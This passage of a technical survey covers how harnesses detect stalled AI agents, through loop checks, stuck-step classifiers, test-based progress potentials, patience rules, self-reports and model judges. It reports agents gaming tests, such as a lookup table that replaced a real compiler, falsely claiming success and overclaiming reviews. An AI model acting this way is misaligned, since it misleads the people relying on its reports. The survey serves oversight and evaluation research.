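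This check works well on the stale-cache run. With k = 1, it compares step 5 with step 6. Both are attempts to correct the answers by editing the same file, and both end in the same assertion failure, so the check could raise an alarm as early as step 6. Step 11 has a different purpose, to find where the wrong value comes from, and a new outcome, so the check should let it pass.

Outcomes also help distinguish systematic search from repetition. If the training error falls from one learning rate to the next, the second run isn't a repeat. If the error stays the same, it's less clear whether the run is a repeat, because the agent may need several such results before it can rule out the learning rate as the cause. Comparing two neighbouring groups may not give the model enough information to judge whether the agent learned anything from the latest result.

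The check was also the slowest of the tool's ten checks in a sample of 20 runs with GPT-4o. It took about 85 seconds per run because the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of candidate groups.

To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues introduced one of ten kinds of failure, including loops, into each of 303 runs. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope's answers included the correct kind in 45.9% of runs, compared with 18.2% when the model got the whole run in a single prompt. These percentages cover all ten kinds, so the loop check alone may be more or less accurate.

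Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, reduce the cost by putting a cheap rule in front of the model. Their system is for small agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works in two stages:

1. A rule compares the action that the agent proposes with a window of recent actions. It flags a repeated pattern, such as scroll after scroll or several clicks at nearly the same point.
2. For flagged actions only, the model that runs the agent decides whether the agent is really stuck.

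Lee and Choi argue that neither stage is reliable by itself. The rule flags legitimate repetition, and a small model often can't assess its own progress. Combining them can still work. Suppose the rule flags 90% of stalled steps and 30% of healthy ones, and the model then confirms 80% of the flagged stalled steps and 10% of the flagged healthy ones. Together they flag 72% of stalled steps but only 3% of healthy ones. The rule should flag steps liberally, because the model can remove a false alarm but can't recover a stall that the rule missed.

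After a confirmed alarm, the system samples four possible next actions, discards those that fit the loop, and has the model choose from the rest. The model usually has alternatives. In repetitive stretches, the four samples were all different 47.7% of the time and all identical only 8.4% of the time.

Lee and Choi tested three agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with five trials per setting. One agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, used only the loop detector. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 33.4% to 35.4% with a limit of 100. A second agent instead used a check on whether it was finishing too early, and gained about four points. The third agent used both.

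A gain of two points is modest, given that results varied between trials with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points. The gain could come from accurate alarms, good replacement actions, or both.

### A classifier trained on stuck steps

Wei and colleagues trained a model on examples to recognise steps where an agent is stuck. The model, a version of the text classifier ModernBERT with 149 million parameters, is small enough for a harness to run at every step. It takes the agent's reasoning and action from the current step and up to five earlier steps, and outputs the probability that the agent is stuck. If the probability passes a threshold, a larger model takes over.

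To create training data, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.2 go through 300 runs five times and mark the steps where the agent seemed stuck. They labeled a step as stuck if at least three passes marked it and as healthy if none did, and they left out the rest.

On a held-out fifth of the data, the monitor found 92.0% of the stuck steps, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct, for a combined F1 score of 91.5%. A separate pass by GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% against the same labels, so the small model reproduced the large one's judgement almost as well as the large one did.

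This doesn't show that a person would agree with the labels. The test also left out the ambiguous steps, which a live monitor can't avoid. The labelling prompt may also have biased the labels. Its template for a run that never got stuck includes the summary "Agent completed task successfully", which could have led GPT-5.2 to label steps as stuck mainly in runs that failed.

A classifier can recognise a repeated attempt even when the actions differ, which a fingerprint can't do. In one of the labelled examples, an agent is looking for the purchase button on a game's web page when a menu opens by accident. It tries to close the menu by pressing Escape, and then by clicking elsewhere on the page. Both actions have the same small purpose, and neither brings the agent closer to the purchase.

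In another example, an agent clicks back and forth between two spreadsheet cells, and at five of six steps it writes that its repeated clicks aren't working. A classifier could learn to recognise such admissions instead of the stall itself. But the agent in the stale-cache run might describe each wrong edit as a promising new idea. The monitor would then have little evidence of the stall, because its input omits the observations, including the repeated assertion failure.

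Wei and colleagues also tested whether the alarms come at useful times. They combined the stuck monitor with a second classifier that picks out milestones for the larger model to check. On OSWorld, a small agent with this system solved 58.2% of tasks at $0.05 each. When the larger model instead checked the run at fixed intervals, the best result was 55.1% at $0.07. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stuck monitor and how much from the milestone classifier.

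### What each study counts as a stall

Whether a run has stalled depends on the agent's chance of success, but none of the labels in these studies measures that chance. Language models assigned most of the labels, and most of the label definitions already assume that a stalled step resembles an earlier one.

| Study | Who decided that a step was stalled | Must it resemble earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
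| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Kimi-K3, with one expert rechecking 100 outputs | Yes, because the judge saw only steps that a repetition detector had flagged |
| Bi and colleagues | The researchers, who inserted the loops and checked them by hand | Yes, and there must be no observable progress |
| Lee and Choi | The agent's own model | Yes, because the rule must first find a repeated pattern |
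| Wei and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Not always, since several steps without meaningful progress also count |

If the definition used for labeling requires similarity, a similarity detector will match the labels partly because both rely on similarity. The test also excludes unproductive work that looks new at every step, so a detector can score well and still miss such work.

Yang and colleagues had Kimi-K3 search 1,350 finished runs for exploratory steps that were much broader or more resource-intensive than necessary and returned little useful information. It found that 400 of the runs (29.6%) had at least one. A human expert reviewed 100 of these judgements, confirmed all 20 positives and changed 10 of the 80 negatives to positive, so the true share is probably higher. Yang and colleagues didn't try to detect these steps during a run, because a broad search is sometimes justified and they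 had no dependable rule for telling when.

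## Measuring progress from the state of the work

A harness can also ignore what the agent writes and check what it has changed. After each step, it can run the project's tests, count how many items on a list are done, or record which of the important files the agent has read. Each check produces a score, and a stall shows up as a stretch in which the score stops rising. Rewording doesn't raise the score, and neither do six different edits that fix nothing.

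The simplest score comes from a list of milestones. *Taming Scylla* (2026) divides the number of progress steps an agent has achieved by the number expected. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, also has a stricter measure that counts only the stages passed before the first failure. If an agent fails the third of five stages and passes the rest, the first method gives 4/5 and the second gives 2/5. The stricter measure makes more sense when later stages depend on earlier ones. Both are coarse, since an agent may need a hundred actions to reach a single milestone.

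### Scoring files and tests

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only a run's final result, so useful and useless steps get the same credit. To train coding agents, *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the state after each step a potential, a number that rises as the work advances, and rewards the step by the change in that number. For bug fixes, the potential has two parts.

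The navigation potential measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. The relevant files are those that the reference solution changes, or those that the makers of the dataset marked. Each file f has an exposure q between 0 and 1:

q(f, t) = max(q(f, t−1), exposure observed at step t)

A file's observed exposure at step t is 0 if the file doesn't appear, 0.2 if a search lists its path, and 1 if the agent reads its contents. A failed read adds nothing. The navigation potential is the average exposure over all relevant files. With two relevant files, a search that lists both gives 0.2, and opening one then raises the average to 0.6.

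Because we take the maximum exposure so far, the first full reading of a file raises its exposure to 1 and later readings add nothing. Without the maximum, the file's exposure would fall to 0 whenever the agent turned to something else and return to 1 when the agent reopened it, so every rereading would look like a gain.

The verification potential measures the state of the tests:

Φ_veri = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

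Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The bracket equals 1 if b is above 0 and 0 otherwise. This fixed penalty matters because a project may have hundreds of initially passing tests. If an edit breaks one of 200, the proportional penalty is only 0.0025, but the fixed penalty raises the total penalty to 0.1025.

The overall potential is a weighted sum, and the reward for step t is the difference between two neighbouring values:

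Φ_t = 0.05 × Φ_navi + 0.2 × Φ_veri

r_t = Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}

With these weights, fixing one of four failing tests earns 0.05, as much as reading every relevant file.

A second sandbox can run the tests while the agent carries on working, by replaying every action that changes the repository. In one training run on bug fixes, this added only about two seconds to the average attempt. Testing was much slower when agents had to write whole repositories, with one round taking about 309 seconds. Even with four extra sandboxes per attempt, only 35% of attempts had all their results ready by the time they ended. Training can wait for the remaining results, but a live alarm that relied on them would often come too late.

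### Why the reward is a difference

An agent that is rewarded for gains but not penalised for losses could earn reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing a test. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

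With differences in potential, the gains and losses around any circle cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such differences to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other added reward can change the best policy unless the task meets further conditions. In general form, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

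F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises its total reward over a run. SWE-MILE gives each step its own gain plus a reduced share of later gains, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly.

Klassen also points out that a good potential would approximate the value of each state under the best policy. If the potential were the agent's own value, each change in it would be V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1}), which is progress as defined at the start. A potential built from files and tests is a substitute that is easier to compute, but it works only to the extent that those files and tests track the chance of success.

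The training results suggest that they do to some extent. Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training signal | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 59.4% | 115.5 |
| Final result and navigation | 60.7% | 96.4 |
| Final result and verification | 62.0% | 87.3 |
| All three | 63.8% | 81.8 |

The test results helped more than the file reading, and the model trained on both solved more tasks in fewer turns. Each figure comes from the best of several checkpoints, so all are probably a little high. The figures show the potentials are useful for training, but don't measure how accurately a flat potential identifies a stall.

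### The potential in the stale-cache run

If no edit in the stale-cache run breaks an older test, the verification potential equals the share of the four fail-to-pass tests that pass.

| Steps | Verification potential afterwards | Change in potential | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/4 | +0.25 | |
| 5–10 (six wrong edits) | 1/4 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 11 (log line) | 1/4 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 12 (fix) | 4/4 | +0.75 | +0.30 |

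The flat stretch shows that the six edits were useless, however different they look. But step 11, the most valuable step of the run, also scores zero. The navigation potential may not help either, because if the agent read the cache code during its first four steps, that file has already reached its maximum exposure.

Like ProCredit, SWE-MILE partly makes up for this in training by passing credit backwards. A step receives 0.2 × 0.9^d of the reward earned d steps later. The fix at step 12 earns 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the log line gets 0.027. But the last wrong edit also gets 0.024, and the first gets 0.014, because a step's share depends only on how close it is to the gain.

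### How long to wait for a gain

Useful steps can leave the score flat, so a detector has to wait before it raises an alarm. Under a patience rule, it waits for k steps in a row without a gain. The idea comes from model training, where engineers stop training once performance on validation data no longer improves, as *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes.

The next table compares two values of k on the stale-cache run and a second invented run. The second run is the same up to step 10, but the agent never adds the log line and keeps making wrong edits until it reaches the 100-step limit.

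| Patience | Run that would succeed at step 12 | Run that never finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | Alarm after step 7 | Alarm after step 7, with 93 steps left |
| k = 8 | No alarm | Alarm after step 12, with 88 steps left |

If every alarm ends the run, the shorter patience stops the hopeless run five steps sooner but also stops the successful run before it succeeds. The longer patience lets the successful run finish but allows all six wrong edits. A patience of 7 would be especially unlucky, because the alarm would come right after step 11, when the agent has just found the fault.

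Real runs show the same conflict. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages. They saved every version of each solution, reran all the tests on it and labelled how it changed from the previous version. A change is labelled "stuck" if some tests fail and every test result is the same as before.

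When Gemma, a small open model, wrote OCaml, a stuck change led to another stuck change 1,196 times and directly to a version that passed every test only 53 times. Waiting for a stuck agent to recover was therefore mostly unproductive, and 31% of the repeated stuck changes returned to an earlier version of the code. Yet in one run, the agent went through 14 stuck loops before it finally identified the error and passed every test. A rule that stopped runs after ten versions without progress would have ended that run before it succeeded.

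The agent in that run had the right algorithm throughout but couldn't get it to compile. Compile errors occurred in 92% of Gemma's failed OCaml versions. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, so the test score is the same whether one error remains or twenty. A harness that also tracked compiler errors could detect some of the progress made before the program compiles.

A count of passing tests can also hide changes, because it stays the same when an edit fixes one test and breaks another. Wu and colleagues compare the result of each test, so they can distinguish this case, which they call "churn", from "stuck". Churn isn't necessarily progress, but it shows that the agent's edits are having an effect.

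A harness also needs a definition of a step. In SWE-MILE's training run on bug fixes, an average attempt had about 47 turns, but only four changed the repository and triggered the tests. A patience of eight turns could therefore raise an alarm while a healthy agent was still reading the code. Counting only the turns that change the repository avoids this, but an agent that reads forever would never trigger the alarm. A harness could use two limits, a short one counted in repository changes and a much longer one counted in turns.

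Some systems set patience very low. *Rule2DRC* (2026) evaluates a method that writes tests to tell candidate programs apart and gives up after a set number of failed attempts in a row. With one model, raising that number from one to three increased the success rate from 63.8% to 64.6% and the running time from 188 to 227 minutes. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) uses a patience of two so that one noisy round doesn't end the loop. Noise is a bigger problem in machine-learning experiments, where a score can rise or fall by chance.

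*AdaPlanBench* (2026) also uses a patience of two, but it counts new information as a gain. Its agents plan under constraints that they discover by violating them. The run ends when an agent goes two turns without violating a new constraint, since it is then only repeating known mistakes. A failed plan that reveals a new constraint resets the count, much as the log line at step 11 should. This works because the benchmark has a complete list of constraints, but nobody has such a list of the facts an agent needs to discover to fix an unfamiliar bug.

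A patience rule can also end a run that continues after the task is done. In 44 of Wu and colleagues' runs, Gemma wrote a solution that passed every test but never got a result showing that it passed. In 43 of these runs, it never ran the supplied tests, although the prompt told it to. It typically kept working for another 3 to 29 turns, depending on the language. A harness that ran the tests itself could have stopped each run at the first full pass.

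### When the visible tests pass

Stopping at the first full pass is safe only if the tests cover the task. According to the prompt in that study, only the supplied tests mattered, which is rarely true of real software.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can diverge from working software. Their 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see and run one set of tests, most of which check a single feature at a time. A second, held-out set combines the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-out test may use all three in one query. The measure is the difference in pass rates:

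gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores tended to grow with the length of the task, measured by the lines of code in a reference solution. For each tenfold increase in code, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the gap, though, since the fitted trend has an R² of 0.21.

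One agent had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent chose the lookup table because it had the higher score on the visible tests. A stall detector that used the same score would have recorded a large gain when the agent abandoned the real compiler.

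Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. As a result, one database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

More steps didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. In that setting, a rise in the visible score was weaker evidence of progress late in a run than early on.

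Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about 9 points.

A gap between visible and held-out test scores doesn't prove that an agent has gamed the tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026) lists other causes, including harder hidden cases and random variation, and compares the agents' gap with that of a good reference design where one exists. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the reference's on the reward scale, and about half of that excess was associated with building size. SpecBench's reference solutions pass both sets of tests, so the held-out tests can be passed, but they may still be harder. The cause matters less for a stall detector, because a visible score at its maximum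 can't register further progress.

Even on smaller tasks, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checked 644 bug-fix patches that had passed their functional tests and found that 221 (34.3%) broke other constraints on the code. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), one model made no revisions in any of 55 cases because its first answers passed every visible test, but five of those answers failed hidden tests. Extra time wouldn't have helped, since the model had no feedback showing what to fix.

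A high score can be misleading too. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on a set of long coding tasks and found that the median run passed 86% of its target tests. Passing the remaining tests may take only a small repair, or it may take a new design, and a score that weights all tests equally, as SWE-MILE's does, doesn't show which.

Held-out tests aren't always the best way to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that on programming-contest problems, a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. But a judge that looks for cheating could easily pass a database whose features don't work together, if they were written honestly.

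### What a harness can measure during a live run

Several of these signals work only if someone has already solved the task. SWE-MILE's navigation potential needs the list of files that the correct fix changes. Its verification potential needs fail-to-pass tests, which developers often write along with the fix. The file list and the tests are available for training and evaluation, where the answer exists but the agent can't see it.

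| Signal | What it requires | Use in a live run |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant files read | Files changed by the reference solution, or similar labels | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests for behaviour that doesn't work yet | Only if someone writes them before the run |
| Older tests that should keep passing | The existing test suite | Yes, to detect damage |
| Held-out tests | Tests that the agent can't see | Only if the user keeps some back |
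| Milestones | A list of checkable stages | Yes, if someone writes the list first |
| The agent's own tests | Tests written during the run | Yes, with caution |

A live harness can still record which files an agent opens or changes, and some learned critics use this record to predict success. But without the reference solution, the harness can't determine which of those files are relevant.

The agent's own tests fill some of the gap, but they can be wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a test with a mistaken expectation can send the repair in the wrong direction. The score may then rise as the agent changes the program to match the mistake. An agent can also raise its score by adding easy tests, so the harness should use the same tests when it compares one step with the next.

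If the harness in the stale-cache run had only the project's older tests, and all of them passed from the start, the score would stay at its maximum from step 1 to step 12 and would not reflect the stall, the log line or the fix. Detecting any of these would require a test that reproduces the wrong answers, which someone would have to write before the agent starts editing.

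## Asking the agent, or another model, whether the work is advancing

In the stale-cache run, anyone who reads the log line can see that the agent has found the fault, but a test score doesn't reflect it. A language model can read the log too, so a harness can ask one whether the work is advancing.

The answer can come from three sources:

- **The agent** reports on its own work.
- **A second model**, usually called a judge, reads the transcript of the run and gives a verdict.
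- **An outside evaluator** measures something that the agent can't change just by writing about it, such as the contents of a database. Held-out tests are another example.

A judge that reads only the transcript depends on what the agent checked. If the agent writes that its fix works but never runs the tests, the transcript contains no result to confirm or refute the claim. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore distinguishes judges that score a fixed text from those that can collect missing evidence, for example by running the code. A judge that can collect evidence can act as an outside evaluator.

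### What agents report about their own progress

Much agent software relies on the agent's own report to decide when to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 end a run on a signal from the model, such as a set phrase or a reply with no tool call. In one of their test runs, an agent had to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 Mbps, but it declared the task done at 27.5 Mbps and the run ended.

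To test reports throughout a run, Wang and colleagues used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

| Tag | When to use it |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't done |
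| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

To work out the correct tag for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read the environment's state. They did this before looking at the agent's own tag. The state doesn't show whether the agent still needs information, so they accepted either NEEDS_INFO or READY until the agent had changed something.

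Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. The next table gives the share of correct tags for five of the other seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

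The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting fault. Both models wrapped replies in JSON, a data format that the original scoring program rejected.

The older models were nearly always wrong mid-task, usually because they understated progress. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. The wording of the tags may explain some of these errors. An agent that has changed one setting and then asks the customer what happened is mid-task, but it is also gathering information, so NEEDS_INFO is an understandable choice.

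The newer models' reluctance to report completion may also be partly a matter of definition. The correct tag became COMPLETED as soon as the environment met the task's conditions. GPT-6 Astra seems to have waited for the customer to confirm the fix. It used the tag in none of the 42 messages that came after the problem was solved but before the customer gave any sign of knowing it. (This count leaves out tasks that end with a transfer to a human.)

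Tau2-bench doesn't show whether a model fails to identify the stage or only fails to report it correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios with fixed histories. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should report that the task is still in progress. Models often called the next tool instead, or replied without a tag. Six of the seven models in the main test did significantly worse before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Adding the true stage to the prompt generally didn't close the gap, which means that much of the problem in StageIF was in reporting the stage.

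In another StageIF test, the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but the share of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Some of these models may, understandably, have treated their own part as finished. Still, the result suggests that an agent that can't continue may report that it is done.

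All of these tests measure whether a model can name the stage of a task, not whether it can notice a stall. During the six wrong edits in the stale-cache run, the correct tag is POST_OBS every time, so an agent could get every tag right without showing that it was stuck.

One can also ask more directly how likely the run is to succeed, which gives an estimate of value. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding runs for 100 tasks. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a run, a second copy of the agent's model read the run so far and estimated its chance of success. It could inspect the code but not execute it. Across three models and three checkpoints, the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, so the estimates were often little better than guesses.

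A fall in confidence was not a sign that a run would fail, either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and it fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A harness that treated falling confidence as an alarm would have flagged nearly every run, including those that succeeded.

An agent's final report can be misleading even when the agent's history contradicts it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A harness could catch this error without a judge by comparing the required files with the files the agent opened.

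### Three evaluators on one task

Park and Choi compared all three sources of judgement on a task with no obvious test. The agent edits a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy to get more people to sign up. A simulator stands in for the visitors and calculates the chance of a sign-up from four features: whether the page has a clear prompt to sign up, how large the page is, how many steps the process has and how long the copy is. It uses the same simulated visitors in every cycle of a run, so the number of sign-ups changes only when the site does.

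The simulator ran on a network that the agent couldn't reach. To check this, Park and Choi placed a secret string there and confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't fetch it.

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent made a change, and an evaluator either accepted it or had it rolled back. The agent and its tools stayed the same, and each of three evaluators controlled three runs:

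- The self-report evaluator accepted a change if the agent edited the files and explained why the edit should help. The agent always did both, so this evaluator accepted everything.
- The transcript-only judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up counts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could put visitors off.
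- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Over half of the changes the agent called improvements brought no improvement. The sign-up counts below are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements rejected | Highest count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
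| Transcript-only judge | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one self-report run, the agent spent three cycles cutting several sign-up steps and rewriting the page around a clear prompt, which raised the count from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, each of which lowered the count, leaving it at 91. The run's own record still listed six improvements in a row.

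The judge wrongly accepted some changes and wrongly rejected others, and its reasons were plausible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change seemed to make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task in which the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of copy. The judge made no errors on this task, whereas half of the changes that the self-report evaluator accepted achieved nothing. The judge could evidently apply a standard when it had one. On the first task, it could measure the size of the page but couldn't determine how much size mattered to the simulated visitors.

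The outside evaluator's perfect score was guaranteed because it used the same count that defined an error. The final count also could never fall below the highest. The informative results are that the judge made errors on the first task and none on the second.

Those results come from only 18 changes to the sign-up page. The judge accepted nine, five of them real improvements and four harmful, and rejected the other three real improvements. Picking nine changes at random would include at least five of the eight real improvements about a third of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the judge did better than chance on this task, and its true error rates could be much higher or lower than 44% and 37.5%.

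Another limitation is that the visitors were simulated. Park and Choi set the weight of each feature, which partly determined how often a sensible-looking edit would fail. They argue that real websites behave similarly, since by some reports about two thirds of the ideas experts find plausible don't improve the target measure. But real sign-ups are also slow and noisy, so an evaluator that accepted every rise would also make mistakes.

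A rise in sign-ups may not be an improvement either. One of the judge's three wrong rejections was of a change that removed an email verification step and raised the count by 7. The judge's stated reason was that this would only add unverified sign-ups, and many site owners would agree.

### False claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents' claims in a much larger set of runs, mainly 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of these, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent claimed success in its last message.

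False claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result. This fits the idea that outside checks discourage false claims, though the telecom tasks differ in other ways.

Advani then asked five judge models to distinguish false successes from real ones. The judges read the conversation and the tools' replies under several different instructions. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, it still scored only 0.63.

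A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If people could review 10% of the runs, the ones the classifier flagged would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

The classifier's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Advani labelled failed runs by searching the final message for phrases such as "successfully", and a classifier trained on the same message can partly relearn that rule. A version trained without the final message still scored 0.92, but the same tasks could appear in both its training and test data. When the classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7 or a little below.

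The study also compared the judges and the classifier on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. This is weak evidence against judges because every run had failed, and the score measured how well a method separated agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge would have rated all the runs as failures with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

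### Better evidence or a better judge?

Park and Choi conclude that an evaluator's access to evidence matters more than its strength, and several larger studies support them. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared five evaluators on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, using people's verdicts on 2,586 requirements. All five evaluators used GPT-5.6 Sol. The one that read only the agent's final response had an F1 score of 0.65 for finding unmet requirements, while two that examined the resulting files and data each scored 0.92. The response-only evaluator never scored above 0.70 with any of eight models.

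*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools for searching the web and inspecting the environment. With the tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges on agents' tool calls. Without a reference answer, all six levelled off at 77% to 82% on hard requests, regardless of model capacity.

However, giving a model more evidence doesn't reliably make it a better judge. The judges in Advani's tau2-bench test could see the tools' replies, and some also had the list of expected actions, but they did little better than chance. The word-based classifier did better on the same runs, even allowing for labels that made its results look better than they were. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar pattern when coding models assessed their own work. The models' estimates of success before a run separated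 successes from failures at least as well as their estimates after seeing the finished patch, although the differences could be due to chance.

The choice of model can matter more than access to tools. Without tools, the judges in Shi and colleagues' study scored from 53.5% (GPT-5.1) to 75.1% (Gemini 3 Pro), a gap of 21.6 points, compared with the 13-point gain from tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools also beat GPT-5 mini with them. In Sanayei and colleagues' comparison, an evaluator that could inspect both the transcript and the final data scored 0.52, below the judge that read only the response. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a single false note about an expert's earlier verdict could overturn up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge had collected decisive evidence itself.

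These results are compatible if missing evidence limits how accurate a judge can be, and the judge's skill determines how close it gets to that limit. The sign-up judge had no information about how visitors would respond, so a stronger model would have had little more evidence to use. The tau2-bench judges had far more of the relevant evidence but failed mainly in how they used it. Access to evidence therefore matters more than model strength when a task's results don't appear in the transcript, but this isn't true of judges in general.

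A judge's strength depends on its procedure as well as its model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) put GPT-5.2 into two older judges, but their agreement with people improved only modestly and stayed below that of a judge with a different design.

Sanayei and colleagues built an evaluator, Sauron, that makes it harder to ignore or invent evidence. An investigator model searches the transcript and the final data, and cites a source for each claim it makes. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and the investigator's verdict counts only if the confirmed claims support it. In one example, an agent reported $1,147 of Amazon spending, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron scored 0.96 using the same model and the same kinds of access as the evaluator that scored 0.52.

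Most of these judges assessed finished work, but a stall detector has to assess a partial run. The same approach could still work on the stale-cache run. A judge that had to cite tool results could flag the wrong edits because they led to identical assertion failures, however promising the agent made them sound, and could recognise the log line as progress. If the agent claimed at step 12 that its fix worked without running the tests, the judge would have no result to cite, and the harness would have to run the tests itself.

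## Learned critics that score how promising a run is

A value critic gives a numerical estimate of the agent's chance of success from the current point in a run, whereas a judge gives a verdict based on the evidence in the run. Engineers usually build a critic by training a language model on prefixes of earlier runs whose results they know. If the estimates were accurate, a harness could detect a stall directly by looking for a stretch of steps over which the number doesn't rise.

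### Estimating value by restarting the agent

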